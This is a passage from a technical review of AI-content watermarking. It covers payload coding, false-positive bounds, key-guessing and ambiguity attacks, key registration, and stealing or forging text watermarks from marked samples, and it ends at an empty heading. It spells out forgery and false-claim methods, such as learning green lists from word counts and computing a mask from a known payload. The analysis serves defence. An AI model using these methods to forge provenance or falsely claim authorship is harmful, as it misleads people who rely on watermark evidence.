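A longer payload helps only if the recording can carry the extra bits reliably. An 8-bit payload has a wrong-key bound of 14.5%, which is too high for attribution. A 32-bit payload has a bound of about one in eight million when the verifier forgives two errors, but if 28% of the bits are wrong and the errors are independent, only about 0.2% of genuine clips would pass. To accept a little over half of them, the verifier would have to forgive nine errors, which would raise the bound to 1%. For the 64-bit payload, accepting about half would mean forgiving 23 errors, with a bound of about 1.7%. Both are worse than the 16-bit payload, which has a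 bound of 0.21% and passes nearly every undamaged clip.

### Spending a fixed number of tokens

Text has the same problem, because adding bits leaves fewer tokens for each one. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text via Error Correction Code* (Qu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of putting a 12-bit payload into 200 tokens. The paper describes an early version of the scheme that accepted 92.5% of unmarked texts in Kim and colleagues' test.

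The simpler way is repetition, which gives each of the 12 payload bits about 17 tokens and lets the majority decide its value. Alternatively, the embedder can use an error-correcting code to turn the 12 bits into 23 and give each about nine tokens. The payload can then be recovered even if any three of the 23 bits are wrong. Qu and colleagues point out that to corrupt the payload, an attacker has to flip four of 23 bits instead of one of 12, about twice the share.

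The code also handles random errors better than repetition does. If each token gives the right value 80% of the time, repetition recovers the whole payload in about 97% of texts and the code in 99.9%. If tokens are right only 70% of the time, the figures are 61% and 81%. At 60%, both usually fail, with repetition recovering the payload in 7% of texts and the code in 10%.

In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the code recovered 98.4% of payloads, compared with 85.6% for MPAC, which decodes the payload bits directly by a vote across tokens. After an attacker inserted 50 tokens of other text, the code recovered 90.8% and MPAC 58.4%.

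These are all results for marked text. The 23-bit code has an unusual property, which is that every possible 23-bit string is within three errors of exactly one valid string. A verifier who repairs three errors and accepts any payload therefore accepts every unmarked text. It can avoid this by repairing fewer errors. The table shows the choices for about 200 tokens, assuming that each token is right 80% of the time:

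| Wrong bits forgiven | Marked texts accepted | Unmarked texts accepted, any payload | Unmarked texts accepted, one named payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 0.05% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 93% | 1.2% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 99% | 13.5% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.02% |

The 11 extra bits can detect errors or repair them, and whatever the verifier uses for repair no longer protects against false positives. Measured in bits, the protection under an any-payload rule is at least

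n − L − log₂ Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to ρ

where ten bits of protection mean a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000. Every additional payload bit costs one bit of protection. In a 64-bit string, forgiving one error costs six bits and forgiving a second costs five more. With a 20-bit payload, such a string has a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 26 million if the verifier forgives four errors, and 1 in 3,400 if it forgives eight. With a 32-bit payload and eight forgiven errors, the formula guarantees no protection at all. Under a named-payload rule, the L drops out.

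More redundancy helps correct errors, but with a fixed number of tokens it also makes each bit less reliable. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) studies the best possible compromise in theory and presents two constructions that reach the known lower bound on missed detections for a given limit on false positives.

### Using the votes that the majority discards

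Qu and colleagues suggest a separate test for the watermark's presence before the verifier reads the payload, which avoids part of this trade-off. Their example uses a 4-bit payload, 0111, which a small error-correcting code expands to 0111010. In the marked text, the votes for 0 and 1 on the seven bits were 10–11, 5–11, 7–20, 3–33, 57–1, 0–20 and 18–2. The first bit was wrong by one vote, and the code corrected it.

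Their presence test adds up the votes on the winning side for each bit. In this text the total is 170 of 198, while coin tosses would give about 114, with a standard deviation of about 4. The votes probably aren't independent, since one bit received 58 of them and another only 16, but the mark is still obvious.

The vote margins also show which bits are doubtful. A majority decoder treats both an 11–10 result and a 57–1 result as certain, although the first is almost worthless as evidence and the second is strong. Soft decoding keeps the margins and looks for errors first among the bits with the closest votes. *WeaveMark* combines soft decoding with an even spread of evidence across the bits, and reports the largest gains for long payloads, short texts and edited texts.

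Kim and colleagues also treat the low-entropy tokens that CORE-BREW skips as lost bits. An ordinary decoder would still read bits there, often incorrectly. A code can fill in about twice as many lost bits as it can correct wrong ones, so treating them as lost makes better use of the redundancy.

### Repetition when bits are lost

Repetition is also a poor defence against losses, because it fails if every copy of any one payload bit is lost. Suppose an 8-bit payload is encoded in 24 embedded bits, each with a 50% chance of being lost. With three copies of every payload bit, the verifier recovers the payload 34% of the time. With random linear coding, each embedded bit gives an equation in the payload bits. The verifier then succeeds about 84% of the time, because almost any set of a few more than eight surviving equations is enough to recover the payload.

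Huang and colleagues compared random linear coding with repetition on ToolBench logs from which they had deleted steps at random. Random linear coding tolerated substantially more deletions, and pooling several logs helped further. However, their repetition decoder had no position numbers and needed to find all eight bits intact in a row. They also used different logs for the two methods, 25 for random linear coding and 19 for repetition. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from the strict requirements of the repetition decoder, though the calculation for 24 bits suggests that random linear coding would still do better in a fairer test.

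### Convincing marks and durable marks

In *Attacking Digital Watermarks* (2003), Radu Sion and Mikhail Atallah of Purdue University describe an early form of the trade-off between false positives and durability. They consider an owner who wants to convince a court that a work carries their mark, when the court sets a limit on false positives. They argue that a stricter limit makes the mark easier to remove, even for an attacker who knows nothing about how it works.

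In this model, every version of a work is a point on a plane. A circle around the original contains the versions that are still good enough to use, and the false-positive limit is the share of that circle in which the verifier would find the mark. The attacker starts from the marked copy and moves to a random point nearby. A lower limit shrinks the area the verifier accepts, so more of the usable versions lie outside it. The best random attack succeeds 30% to 35% of the time with a limit of 3%, and at least 40% of the time with a limit of 1%.

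These percentages don't carry over to text. A text can vary in far more than two ways, and Sion and Atallah report a colleague's suggestion that the success rate of random attacks would fall to zero as the number of dimensions grows. They also count false positives among altered versions of the same work, whereas a university is concerned with false positives among unrelated essays. They advise changing the work as much as the permitted loss of quality allows, so that a random change is less likely to produce a usable unmarked version. Using a larger δ in a text watermark follows the same logic.

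The direction of the trade-off carries over when the number of bits is fixed. If KeyBound's verifier tolerated no errors, its wrong-key bound would fall from 1 in 480 to 1 in 65,536, but an attacker could then prevent attribution by corrupting one of the 16 bits instead of three.

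## What would an attacker gain by guessing keys?

The bound of 1 in 480 for KeyBound applies to one wrong key, and an attacker can try many. How useful a successful guess is depends on whether the attacker wants the real key, a text that the real key happens to accept, or a key that happens to accept a particular text.

### Three guesses and their costs

An attacker who finds the real key can mark any text, as often as they like. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this spoofing and treats it as the most serious threat from a stolen key. Finding a λ-bit key by trial takes up to 2^λ attempts. At a trillion attempts per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years. A 32-bit key takes little more than an hour at a million attempts per second. The attacker needs only a little marked text to check the guesses against. If each wrong key has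 a one-in-a-million chance of matching a marked text, about 4,300 wrong 32-bit keys will match the first text, and almost certainly none of those will also match a second.

An attacker can instead submit unmarked texts to the verifier until one passes. With a false-positive rate of p, this takes about 1/p submissions on average. The attacker doesn't learn the key, so each further forgery takes about another 1/p submissions. The verifier can slow the attack by limiting submissions. At 100 a day, a million submissions would take 27 years, although a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would probably pass something on the first day. Publishing scores makes the attack much easier, because the attacker can keep every edit that raises the score.

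Finding a key that accepts a given text also takes about 1/p attempts, but the attacker can make them in private. The detection methods are public, and testing a key on a few hundred tokens takes very little computing. At 10,000 keys per second, a million attempts take less than two minutes. The resulting key can't fool a company that tests with its own key, so it is useful only if someone lets the attacker choose which key to test.

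For the last two guesses, the formula for repeated tests, 1 − (1 − p)^q, gives the chance of at least one success in q independent attempts. The first two rates in the table are for an AgentMark verifier with 8 and 14 surplus equations, respectively.

| Attempts | p = 2⁻⁸ (1 in 256) | p = 2⁻¹⁴ (1 in 16,384) | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.006% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 32% | 0.61% | 0.01% |
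| 1,000 | 98% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 46% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

After 1/p attempts the chance is about 63%, and after 3/p it is 95%.

Repetitive text can greatly reduce the number of keys an attacker has to try if the verifier counts every repeat. In the earlier example of a repetitive page, one key in four gave a z-score above 10, so an attacker would need about four attempts.

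### Keys that are close enough

A decryption key with one wrong bit is normally useless, but a watermark verifier may work with a slightly wrong key because it has to tolerate some damage to the marked material. Bas and Furon (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, study how easily an attacker can find such an equivalent key. One of their examples is an image watermark that rounds each value to one of two interleaved grids, one for 0 and one for 1. The secret key shifts both grids. An attacker whose guess is within a quarter of the grid spacing can still read the bits, and half of all guesses are that close.

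Their measure of security is the effective key length,

ℓ = −log₂ P

where P is the probability that an attacker picks an equivalent key. The grid watermark has an effective key length of one bit, even if the software stores the shift as a 64-bit number.

For a presence test, Bas and Furon count a key as equivalent if it detects nearly all the material marked with the real key, usually 95%, which is harder than accepting one particular text. If a random key accepts any given item with probability p, the fraction of keys that are equivalent can be at most slightly more than p, so the effective key length is at least about −log₂ p. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 13 bits. Bas and Furon's simulated image mark came close to this minimum when it was extremely strong, while fainter marks reached more than 100 bits. Of the two embedding methods they compared, the one that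 better survived added noise also had the longer effective key, so making a mark more robust need not make it less secure.

They also applied the measure to BOWS-2, an international contest in breaking an image watermark. The key specified 30 perpendicular directions in a 256-dimensional space, and an image passed if it lay close enough to any of them. Guessing one direction closely enough was as hard as guessing about 35 bits, and guessing all 30 was as hard as guessing more than 1,050 bits. But the software generated the directions from a 128-bit seed, so an attacker could guess the seed instead. This reduced the effective key length to 128 bits, which was still far too long to guess during the contest.

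All these figures assume an attacker who has seen no marked material. In Bas and Furon's simulations, the effective length fell sharply once the attacker had seen a few marked items. *A New Measure of Watermarking Security* (2013) applies the same measure to spread-spectrum watermarks, which add a faint keyed pattern across a whole signal. It shows that in some settings, estimating the key from marked samples alone is not the best attack.

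### KeyBound's 16-bit mask

KeyBound scrambles the 16-bit payload with a mask made of the first 16 bits of the key, flipping each payload bit where the mask has a 1. Any two keys that share those 16 bits are equivalent, so a 128-bit key protects the payload no better than a 16-bit one.

The verifier tolerates two wrong bits, so about one mask in 480 is close enough to the right one to pass, and the effective key length is only 8.9 bits.

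An attacker who knows the payload of one recording can work out the mask without guessing, because anyone with the detector can read the scrambled bits without the key. If the first four scrambled bits are 1011 and the payload begins 0110, the mask must begin 1101, because the two strings differ in the first, second and fourth places. The same mask then unscrambles every other recording made with that key. Zhu and colleagues say that their guarantee covers a single recording and does not extend to an attacker who knows a payload.

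A forger may not need the mask either. If an owner always uses the same key and payload, all the owner's recordings carry the same 16 scrambled bits. An attacker who can run or imitate the embedder can read those bits from one recording and embed them in other speech. Zhu and colleagues claim no protection against this. They tested a cruder attack, which copies the added sound itself onto another recording, and only about 4% of those copies passed. To prevent re-embedding, they suggest authenticating the payload together with a fingerprint of the recording, but they leave this to future work.

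Hashing a longer key down to 16 bits would not help, because there would still be only 65,536 masks. A new mask for every recording would stop an attacker from reusing a mask they had worked out, but a random guess would still pass once in 480 attempts. A longer mask would need a longer payload, and KeyBound can't carry one reliably.

### Choosing the key after seeing the text

*Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (Adelsbach and Sadeghi, 2003) reports that early researchers assumed authors could prove a work was theirs by showing that it contained their mark. Craver and colleagues then showed how a rival could fake the same evidence. Suppose Alice adds her mark to a photograph and publishes it. Bob finds a pattern that seems to be in the published photograph, claims it as his mark, subtracts it, and presents the result as his original. Bob's mark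 appears in Alice's photograph and Alice's mark appears in Bob's "original", so a judge can't tell which came first.

With text, Bob doesn't even need a fake original. His ambiguity attack depends on four premises:

1. The verifier tests the disputed text under a key that Bob supplies.
2. Nothing proves that the key existed before the text.
3. A randomly drawn key accepts the text with probability p, whoever wrote it.
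4. Bob can afford several times 1/p private attempts.

If all four hold, Bob can almost always produce a key that passes.

The same threshold can therefore be safe for screening but worthless in an ownership dispute. When the university checks 10,000 essays with one fixed key, a false-positive rate of one in a million keeps the chance of any false accusation to about 1%. In a dispute, Bob can try three million keys in five minutes, at 10,000 per second, and has a 95% chance of finding one that passes the same threshold. The judge sees only that key and a p-value of one in a million. The p-value would be right if Bob had chosen the key independently of the text, but he tested keys against the text and discarded the ones that failed.

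Kallas and Furon (2022) conclude in *ROSE* that a verifier should presume the claimant is a usurper. They distinguish how unlikely a random key would be to match from how much work it would take to fake a match, which are easy to confuse when the p-value is low. Faking a match can take very little work even when a random key would be very unlikely to produce one.

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) hides 64 bits in the internal states of selected neurons in a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The verifier accepts if at least 51 bits match. If the bits read with a wrong key behave like coin tosses, about one random key in a million passes. Riaño and colleagues tried 30,000 random keys, and none passed. But a claimant with a copy of the network can look at the states first and then choose neurons and bits that match. Riaño and colleagues confirmed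 that a key made this way can pass.

KeyBound would be just as vulnerable if claimants could supply a key after hearing the recording. Bob would read the scrambled bits from any marked recording, compare them with his own payload, and work out the mask that turns one into the other. That mask would give him a perfect match on the first attempt.

### Why one-way functions are not enough

Several designers tried to stop ambiguity attacks with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The claimant has to show that the mark is the output of this function for a particular original, identity and key. An attacker who finds a pattern in the work would then have to reverse the function to find an original, identity and key that produce it.

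*Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) explains why this can fail. An attacker can choose an original, identity and key, compute the mark in the normal direction, and try other combinations until the detector finds the mark. They never have to reverse the function, so its strength doesn't matter. If the false-positive rate is p, this takes about 1/p attempts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts will probably be enough.

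A one-way function can still remove shortcuts that take fewer than 1/p attempts. For example, the owner of an image classifier marked with ROSE trains it to give random labels to a few dozen secret images, and later proves ownership by presenting the images and their labels. In the simplest version, a usurper can choose other images and alter their pixels invisibly until the classifier returns the labels they need. The work grows only linearly with the number of images, even though the p-value falls exponentially.

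Computing each label from a hash of its own image doesn't help much. The usurper can make the classifier return some label and then change single pixels until the hash gives the same label, which takes about ten attempts per image if there are ten labels. ROSE therefore hashes all the images together. Changing one pixel changes every label, so the usurper must try until enough labels match at once. If the p-value is 2^(−R), this takes about 2^R attempts. With 40 images and a handwritten-digit classifier, R was about 86 bits, which makes the search infeasible.

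ROSE is secure because it combines a hash with a very low p-value. With the same hash but a p-value of 1 in 1,000, an attacker would need to try about a thousand keys to find one that passed by chance.

### Registering keys in advance

The most direct defence is to require proof that the key existed before the text. The owner can publish a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash of the key and a random number, and have an independent service record the time. The hash doesn't reveal the key, and nobody can later find a different key that produces the same hash.

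In MeMark, the commitment covers the key, the owner's identity, the name of the release and a fingerprint of the marked network. The owner has the commitment timestamped before publishing the network. A company that marks text could likewise commit to a key before it marks anything. If a disputed text first appeared after the date of the commitment, nobody could have chosen the key to fit it, and the test keeps its ordinary false-positive rate.

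This works only if each claimant has registered a single key. Otherwise, Bob could register a million keys in January, wait for a text worth claiming, and reveal a key that happens to match it. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026), which marks the layouts of computer chips, sets its thresholds for one committed key. If a claimant has registered M keys, the verifier must divide the acceptable false-positive rate by M and must also know about any keys the claimant registered under other names.

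A claimant who can adjust the test can search for a match in ways other than guessing keys. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) therefore recommends committing to the decoder, the threshold and the calibration procedure as well as the key. It also forbids claimants from retuning the test or leaving out failed tests.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) agrees that timestamps defeat marks forged after the owner has registered, but treats false claims against independently built models as a stronger threat. Someone who wanted to falsely claim text could prepare by searching for a biased key before registering it. A bias of half a percentage point towards green tokens would let about 20% of unmarked 100,000-token books pass a threshold of 4. Kallas and Furon's rule that owners should not choose their keys freely would prevent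 this. For instance, the registrar could add its own random number to the owner's before the software derives the key.

Two registered keys may still both accept the same text. *Robust GNN Watermarking* treats this as inconclusive and says that an earlier timestamp alone is not enough. Adelsbach and Sadeghi raise the more basic problem that the winner of a dispute may not be the author. Two people can argue over a text that a third person wrote, and comparing their marks will not reveal that.

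Adelsbach and colleagues propose a stricter kind of registration, in which a trusted party signs the original, the owner's identity and the key, and the owner embeds the signature as part of the mark. They prove that an attacker who can't contact the trusted party would have to forge its signature. But owners need to contact the trusted party, so an attacker can pose as one and, with unlimited requests, again try combinations until one passes. The trusted party could keep a database and refuse to sign anything that resembles an earlier work.

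Embedding the signature is also impractical for most text. Adelsbach and colleagues say a secure signature is several thousand bits long. At 0.28 bits per token, the limit when choices are equally likely and the verifier doesn't have the model, 3,000 bits would take more than 10,000 tokens. A timestamped commitment can be kept outside the text, so it doesn't use any tokens.

### Longer marks

Without a registrar, the owner can defeat a search by making it very unlikely that any key matches a work by chance. *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Chang, 2004) proves that this can work. Its mark is a sequence of n numbers, each +1 or −1, which a secure generator expands from a seed of only √n bits. As n grows, the chance that an unrelated work matches a given mark falls much faster than the number of possible seeds rises. For large enough n, a work with no valid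 mark embedded in it almost certainly has no matching seed for an attacker to find.

A published work does contain the owner's mark, so Li and Chang also have to show that an attacker can't find a seed for that mark. They argue by contradiction. If an attacker could find valid seeds in marked works, someone could embed a sequence of unknown origin in a random work and give the attacker the marked work. The attacker would sometimes succeed if the sequence came from the generator, but almost never if it was truly random. This would distinguish the generator's output from random numbers, which should be infeasible if the generator is secure.

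The proof needs no trusted party, but its guarantee applies only to very long marks. Kang, Shi and Huang (2006), in *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking*, calculate that n has to exceed 3.07 billion. The figure follows from Li and Chang's settings. The mark is very faint, and the chance that an unrelated work matches one seed is roughly e^(−n/80,000). There are 2^√n seeds, so the expected number of matching seeds falls below one only when

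√n > 80,000 × ln 2 ≈ 55,450

Squaring this gives about 3.07 billion, nearly 12,000 times the number of pixels in a 512 × 512 image. Kang and colleagues propose an alternative for image marks that needs only 1,024 elements. *Practical Security of Non-Invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Memon, 2007) uses a slightly weaker definition of security that lets a designer calculate exact requirements for marks of practical length.

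Text needs far fewer elements because each free choice of word can carry a much stronger signal. Suppose Bob can try 2^64 keys, and the verifier wants his chance of success to be at most 1%. The false-positive rate then has to be about 5 × 10⁻²², which requires a threshold of about 9.6. For a green list with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and an even choice at every token, the average marked text reaches this threshold at about 630 tokens, compared with 156 tokens for a false-positive rate of one in a million.

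A verifier could also allow for every possible 128-bit key, just as it would when picking the best match among 2^128 payloads. To keep the chance of any wrong key matching at one in a million, the threshold must be 14.1 standard deviations, which takes about 1,370 tokens to reach. If every choice is between options with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the text must be roughly 170,000 tokens long. An ownership claim based on a key chosen afterwards is therefore feasible for a long essay with plenty of free choices, but not for a paragraph or most computer code.

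Fixing the payload in advance can make a key harder to guess, just as a longer mark would. Suppose an agent's log carries a 128-bit payload in 136 bits. If Bob can choose both the key and the payload afterwards, he needs to try about 256 keys to find one that passes. If his payload was already on record, each key passes with probability 2⁻¹³⁶, so probably none of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys works. This protects a scheme only if Bob has to search for the key. It would not protect KeyBound, where he could calculate the mask from the payload.

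### Several marks and a random selection

In *A new approach to countering ambiguity attacks*, Sencar, Li and Memon (2007) propose embedding several marks generated by one-way functions. The verifier tests a random selection of them, which the claimant doesn't know in advance. *Combatting ambiguity attacks via selective detection of embedded watermarks* (2007) analyses how far this reduces false positives when the total change to the work is limited.

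Suppose one key generates ten marks, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the verifier picks three at random and requires all of them to pass. Unmarked text passes once in a million times. If Bob knew which three the verifier would pick, he would need to try about a million keys to find one that passes. If he doesn't know, he can find a key under which some three of the ten marks pass in about 9,000 attempts, but the verifier will pick those three in only one dispute in 120. Finding a key under which six marks pass takes about five billion attempts, and that key still wins only one dispute in six. The verifier must pick the three marks after Bob submits his key, and must not let him try again with a new selection.

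The disadvantage is that ten marks must share one text. With even choices, each mark needs about 37 tokens to reach its threshold on average, so the text needs about 370. At that length, each mark passes only about half the time, and all three selected marks pass in one genuine text in eight. A single mark with a threshold of 7.3 would make better use of the 370 tokens, since half of genuine texts would pass and Bob would need about seven trillion attempts. Random selection is more useful when the detector has a high false-positive rate that the verifier can't lower, which is the problem Sencar and colleagues set out to solve.

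## Can a watermark be forged by studying marked text?

An attacker with enough marked text can often work out which words the key favours and write text that passes as watermarked, without finding the key. The odds of guessing a key don't cover this attack, because they are calculated for an attacker who knows nothing about the key. The attack's success depends mainly on how often the same keyed preferences recur in the samples.

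### Preferences show up as frequencies

Suppose a provider uses one fixed green list for every text, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and the list includes "grey" but not "overcast". Where the unmarked model would choose each word half the time, the marked model chooses "grey" 88% of the time. In 100 such places, an attacker will find "grey" about 88 times in marked text and about 50 times in ordinary text. The difference is more than seven standard deviations, so "grey" is almost certainly green. Repeating the comparison for thousands of other words gives the attacker a rough copy of the list.

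A forger needs only a rough copy of the watermark. If 65% of the forger's tokens are green, the average z-score is 0.3√T, which reaches a threshold of 4 at about 180 tokens. Raising the threshold to 6, for a false-positive rate of one in a billion, only increases the length needed to about 400 tokens. The false-positive rate doesn't apply to this forger because it is calculated for writers who know nothing about the key.

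Most designs make the list harder to copy by changing the favoured words with the context. If the context is just the preceding token, the attacker has to learn a separate list for each token, but common tokens provide plenty of examples. In 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each, a word that makes up one token in 20 appears 100,000 times, so the attacker sees about 100,000 examples of what follows it. If the context is the last four tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Most of those in the samples will appear only once, so the attacker learns very little about their lists.

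Distortion-free watermarks have the same weakness, because a provider uses one key for many texts. Whenever a context recurs under that key, the embedder favours the same next words.

### Forgery for less than $50

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024), from ETH Zurich, gave the first realistic demonstration of such forgery. The attacker knows the watermark's design but not its key, and can use the marked model only by sending prompts and reading the replies. The attack compares word frequencies in those replies with those in ordinary text, then makes the attacker's own language model favour the words that seem to be green.

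The attacker could produce any number of forgeries for a one-time cost of under $50 at ChatGPT's prices, and more than 80% passed on average. The main target was SelfHash, a version of the green list that earlier researchers had thought safe. The attacker didn't need access to the detector, and text from their own model worked well enough in place of unmarked text from the provider's model. They could also make their model avoid the green words, which raised the success rate for removing the SelfHash mark by paraphrase from almost 0% to over 85% in the hardest settings.

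Forgery succeeds much more often when the attacker has more marked samples. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) tried a similar attack on the SelfHash mark and counted only harmful texts as successes. With 100 marked samples, an attacker who had the same model as the provider succeeded 9% of the time, and one with a smaller model 4%. With 10,000 samples, the rates were 79% and 63%. When harmless texts also counted, success rates were as high as 100%.

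### Letting a model learn the mark

An attacker can also train a model on marked text. The model tends to inherit the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity. An, Park and colleagues (2025) used this effect for forgery in *DITTO*. They trained an open model on about 10,000 marked replies and compared its word preferences before and after training. Differences that persist across many contexts come largely from the watermark, and the attacker can add them to the preferences of an unmarked model.

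DITTO doesn't require the attacker to know which watermark the provider uses or what probabilities the provider's model assigns. An and colleagues report that it works against both green lists and marks that change only how the software draws each token. They could also strengthen the forged mark without noticeably reducing text quality. However, the provider's and attacker's models in their experiments both came from Meta's Llama 3 family, which may have made the mark easier to transfer. DITTO also requires enough computing power to train a model, while the 2024 attack mostly involves counting.

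A third attack, Adaptive Stealing, deals with an attacker who doesn't know which of the preceding tokens affect the favoured words. It keeps a separate estimate for each possibility and chooses between them at every step of writing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, gave it 10,000 marked texts and no access to the detector. They then tested forgeries of 200 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ranges cover two provider models and two sets of prompts:

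| Watermark | Genuine marked texts accepted | 2024 attack accepted | Adaptive Stealing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 6–19% | 36–48% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 2–4% | 4–13% |
| A distortion-free mark that adjusts probabilities | 97–100% | 5–9% | 18–20% |

The 2024 attack did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, partly because they gave it fewer samples than it was designed for and hid the watermark's settings. Against the green list, Adaptive Stealing needed about 2,000 marked texts to match the 2024 attack's results with 10,000.

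The forgeries were also short. Their average z-score against the green list was about 2.7, while genuine texts scored 8 to 9. An 800-token forgery of the same kind would average about 5.4 and usually pass even a threshold of 4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack damages the text relatively heavily.

The 13% rate for SynthID-Text is low, but it is 13 times the rate for unmarked text. A forger who wants to embarrass a provider may need only one success. Even without access to the detector, the forger can publish every attempt, and about one in eight would pass.

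### Which designs resist forgery?

Carmona, Irureta and colleagues compared eight existing watermarks and one of their own in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (November 2026). They used three forgery methods. The simplest counted words in 200 marked texts, another used the 2024 attack with 5,000 to 12,000 texts, and the third trained a model on 10,000 texts. Each method produced 600 forgeries of 200 tokens, which the researchers tested at a false-positive rate of 5%.

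They also measured how much of the mark an attacker could erase by editing. The table shows results for the most successful forger and the most damaging edit, first on the small model OPT-1.3B and then on Mistral-7B.

| Watermark | What determines the favoured words | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Last few tokens | 6% / 9% | 66% / 68% |
| DiPmark | Last few tokens | 9% / 8% | 91% / 92% |
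| Green list, long context | Last few tokens | 5% / 7% | 93% / 80% |
| Green list, short context | Last token | 94% / 90% | 37% / 41% |
| Unigram | Nothing (fixed list) | 100% / 100% | 15% / 18% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87% / 94% | 25% / 22% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 96% / 97% | 100% / not tested |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 97% / 99% | 100% / not tested |
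| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% / 56% | 53% / 60% |

The forgers mostly succeeded against marks with a more stable key, but almost never against marks that depend on the last few tokens. Paraphrasing works better against this second group, because marks with a long context survive edits less well. SemStamp and k-SemStamp resist both forgery and removal poorly, because an attacker has few keyed regions to learn and the verifier can't find the sentences once someone removes the punctuation.

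With the false-positive rate set at 5%, a forgery rate of 5% means that the attacker learned nothing useful. The forgers of SynthID-Text succeeded in 9% of 600 attempts, which would rarely happen by chance and suggests that they learned a little about the watermark. Carmona and colleagues' claim that marks of this family "cannot be forged" is therefore too strong, especially since Zhang and colleagues reached 13% under a stricter test.

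The evidence for the green list with a long context is also limited, because it was tested only against the forger with 200 texts. Carmona and colleagues left out the stronger attacks because they had failed against SynthID-Text and DiPmark. But those two marks are distortion-free, while a green list gives favoured words a constant boost, so a forger might learn more from its output.

KeyedLex is an attempt at a compromise. The grammar of the previous sentence selects one of four secret green lists for the next one. An attacker can see when the list changes but has to learn all four. The verifier tries every list on each sentence, so it can often still find the mark after someone rewords the previous sentence. Forgers succeeded less often than against the marks that survive paraphrasing, but their success rates of 33% and 56% are still far too high for the mark to be used as evidence. Part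 of their success comes from the verifier trying every list. On OPT-1.3B, a forger who favoured a random list passed 14% of the time.

The companies' marks seem to be among those that resist forgery. Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text also depends on a few preceding words. But Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google released it, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are not public. Resistance to forgery would depend heavily on how many preceding words each version uses.

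### Why the 2024 attack succeeded

SelfHash's high forgery rate in 2024 is compatible with the 2026 comparison, even though SelfHash also looks at several tokens, because it uses them differently. It gives a number to each of the three preceding tokens and to the candidate for the next one. Only the token with the lowest number, together with the candidate, determines whether the candidate is green. A token with a very low number therefore decides the colours whenever it appears in the window, whatever the other tokens are.

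Each colour effectively depends on one token of context, so an attacker sees the same preferences repeatedly. This resembles the green list with a short context, which forgers copied at least 90% of the time in the 2026 comparison. SynthID-Text hashes the last four tokens together, so changing any of them produces new preferences. Jovanović and colleagues also tested a variant that sums the numbers of three preceding tokens, and found it harder to forge.

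An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They built four green lists, each dependent on a single token between one and four places back. They then measured the chance that a random forgery scores higher than a random unmarked text, which is 50% if the attacker learned nothing. When the attacker looked at the right token, the result was over 99% for the first three lists. The attack considered only the last three tokens, so it missed the one that controlled the fourth list, and the adaptive version reached just 61%. An attacker who looked one place further back would probably have copied that list too, so using a more distant token gives little protection if only one token matters.

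The strength of the mark probably also contributed. Aremu and colleagues give the settings from 2024 as γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, while Carmona and colleagues call a δ of 2 the usual value. If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, the chance of choosing the green one is 88% at δ = 2 and 98% at δ = 4, so the stronger setting makes green words easier for an attacker to identify.

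### Hiding the key from word counts

*TANGO*, the 2026 watermark for diffusion language models, is designed to keep the frequency of each word normal even though it has a stable key. The key gives every token one of three colours. When the model fills in a position, the embedder favours a colour that depends on the colour of a nearby token, so it boosts a word next to some neighbours and not others. If the three colours are equally common, these effects cancel out, and each word appears about as often in marked text as in unmarked text.

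The researchers compared this with a fixed green list, ranking words by how much more often they appeared in marked text. On the same scale from 50% to 100%, the ranking scored 74% at separating green from red words after 25 texts and 81% after 100. For TANGO, it still scored 50% after 200 texts. Every forgery built from these counts passed the test for the fixed list, and none passed TANGO's.

Counting pairs of words is more effective, because TANGO's mark consists of relations between words. After 200 texts, this attack distinguished the favoured pairs from the others with a score of 62%, or 78% for pairs it had seen at least three times. When the attacker pushed with moderate strength, 4% of the forgeries passed TANGO's test, and 51% of those aimed at the fixed list passed that list's test. At twice that strength, the figures were 55% and 98%.

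TANGO is clearly harder to forge than a fixed list, but the attack used only 200 texts, compared with 10,000 in other experiments. It also estimated each pair separately, although the secret is only one colour per word. An attack that combined evidence from many pairs would probably need fewer texts. TANGO is also more sensitive to editing than a fixed list. After 30% of the words were deleted from texts by the model LLaDA, the verifier detected 68% of the texts marked with TANGO and 96% of those marked with a fixed list.

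The researchers recommend that providers change the key at intervals, to limit how much text an attacker can collect under any one key.

### Looking for signs of a forgery

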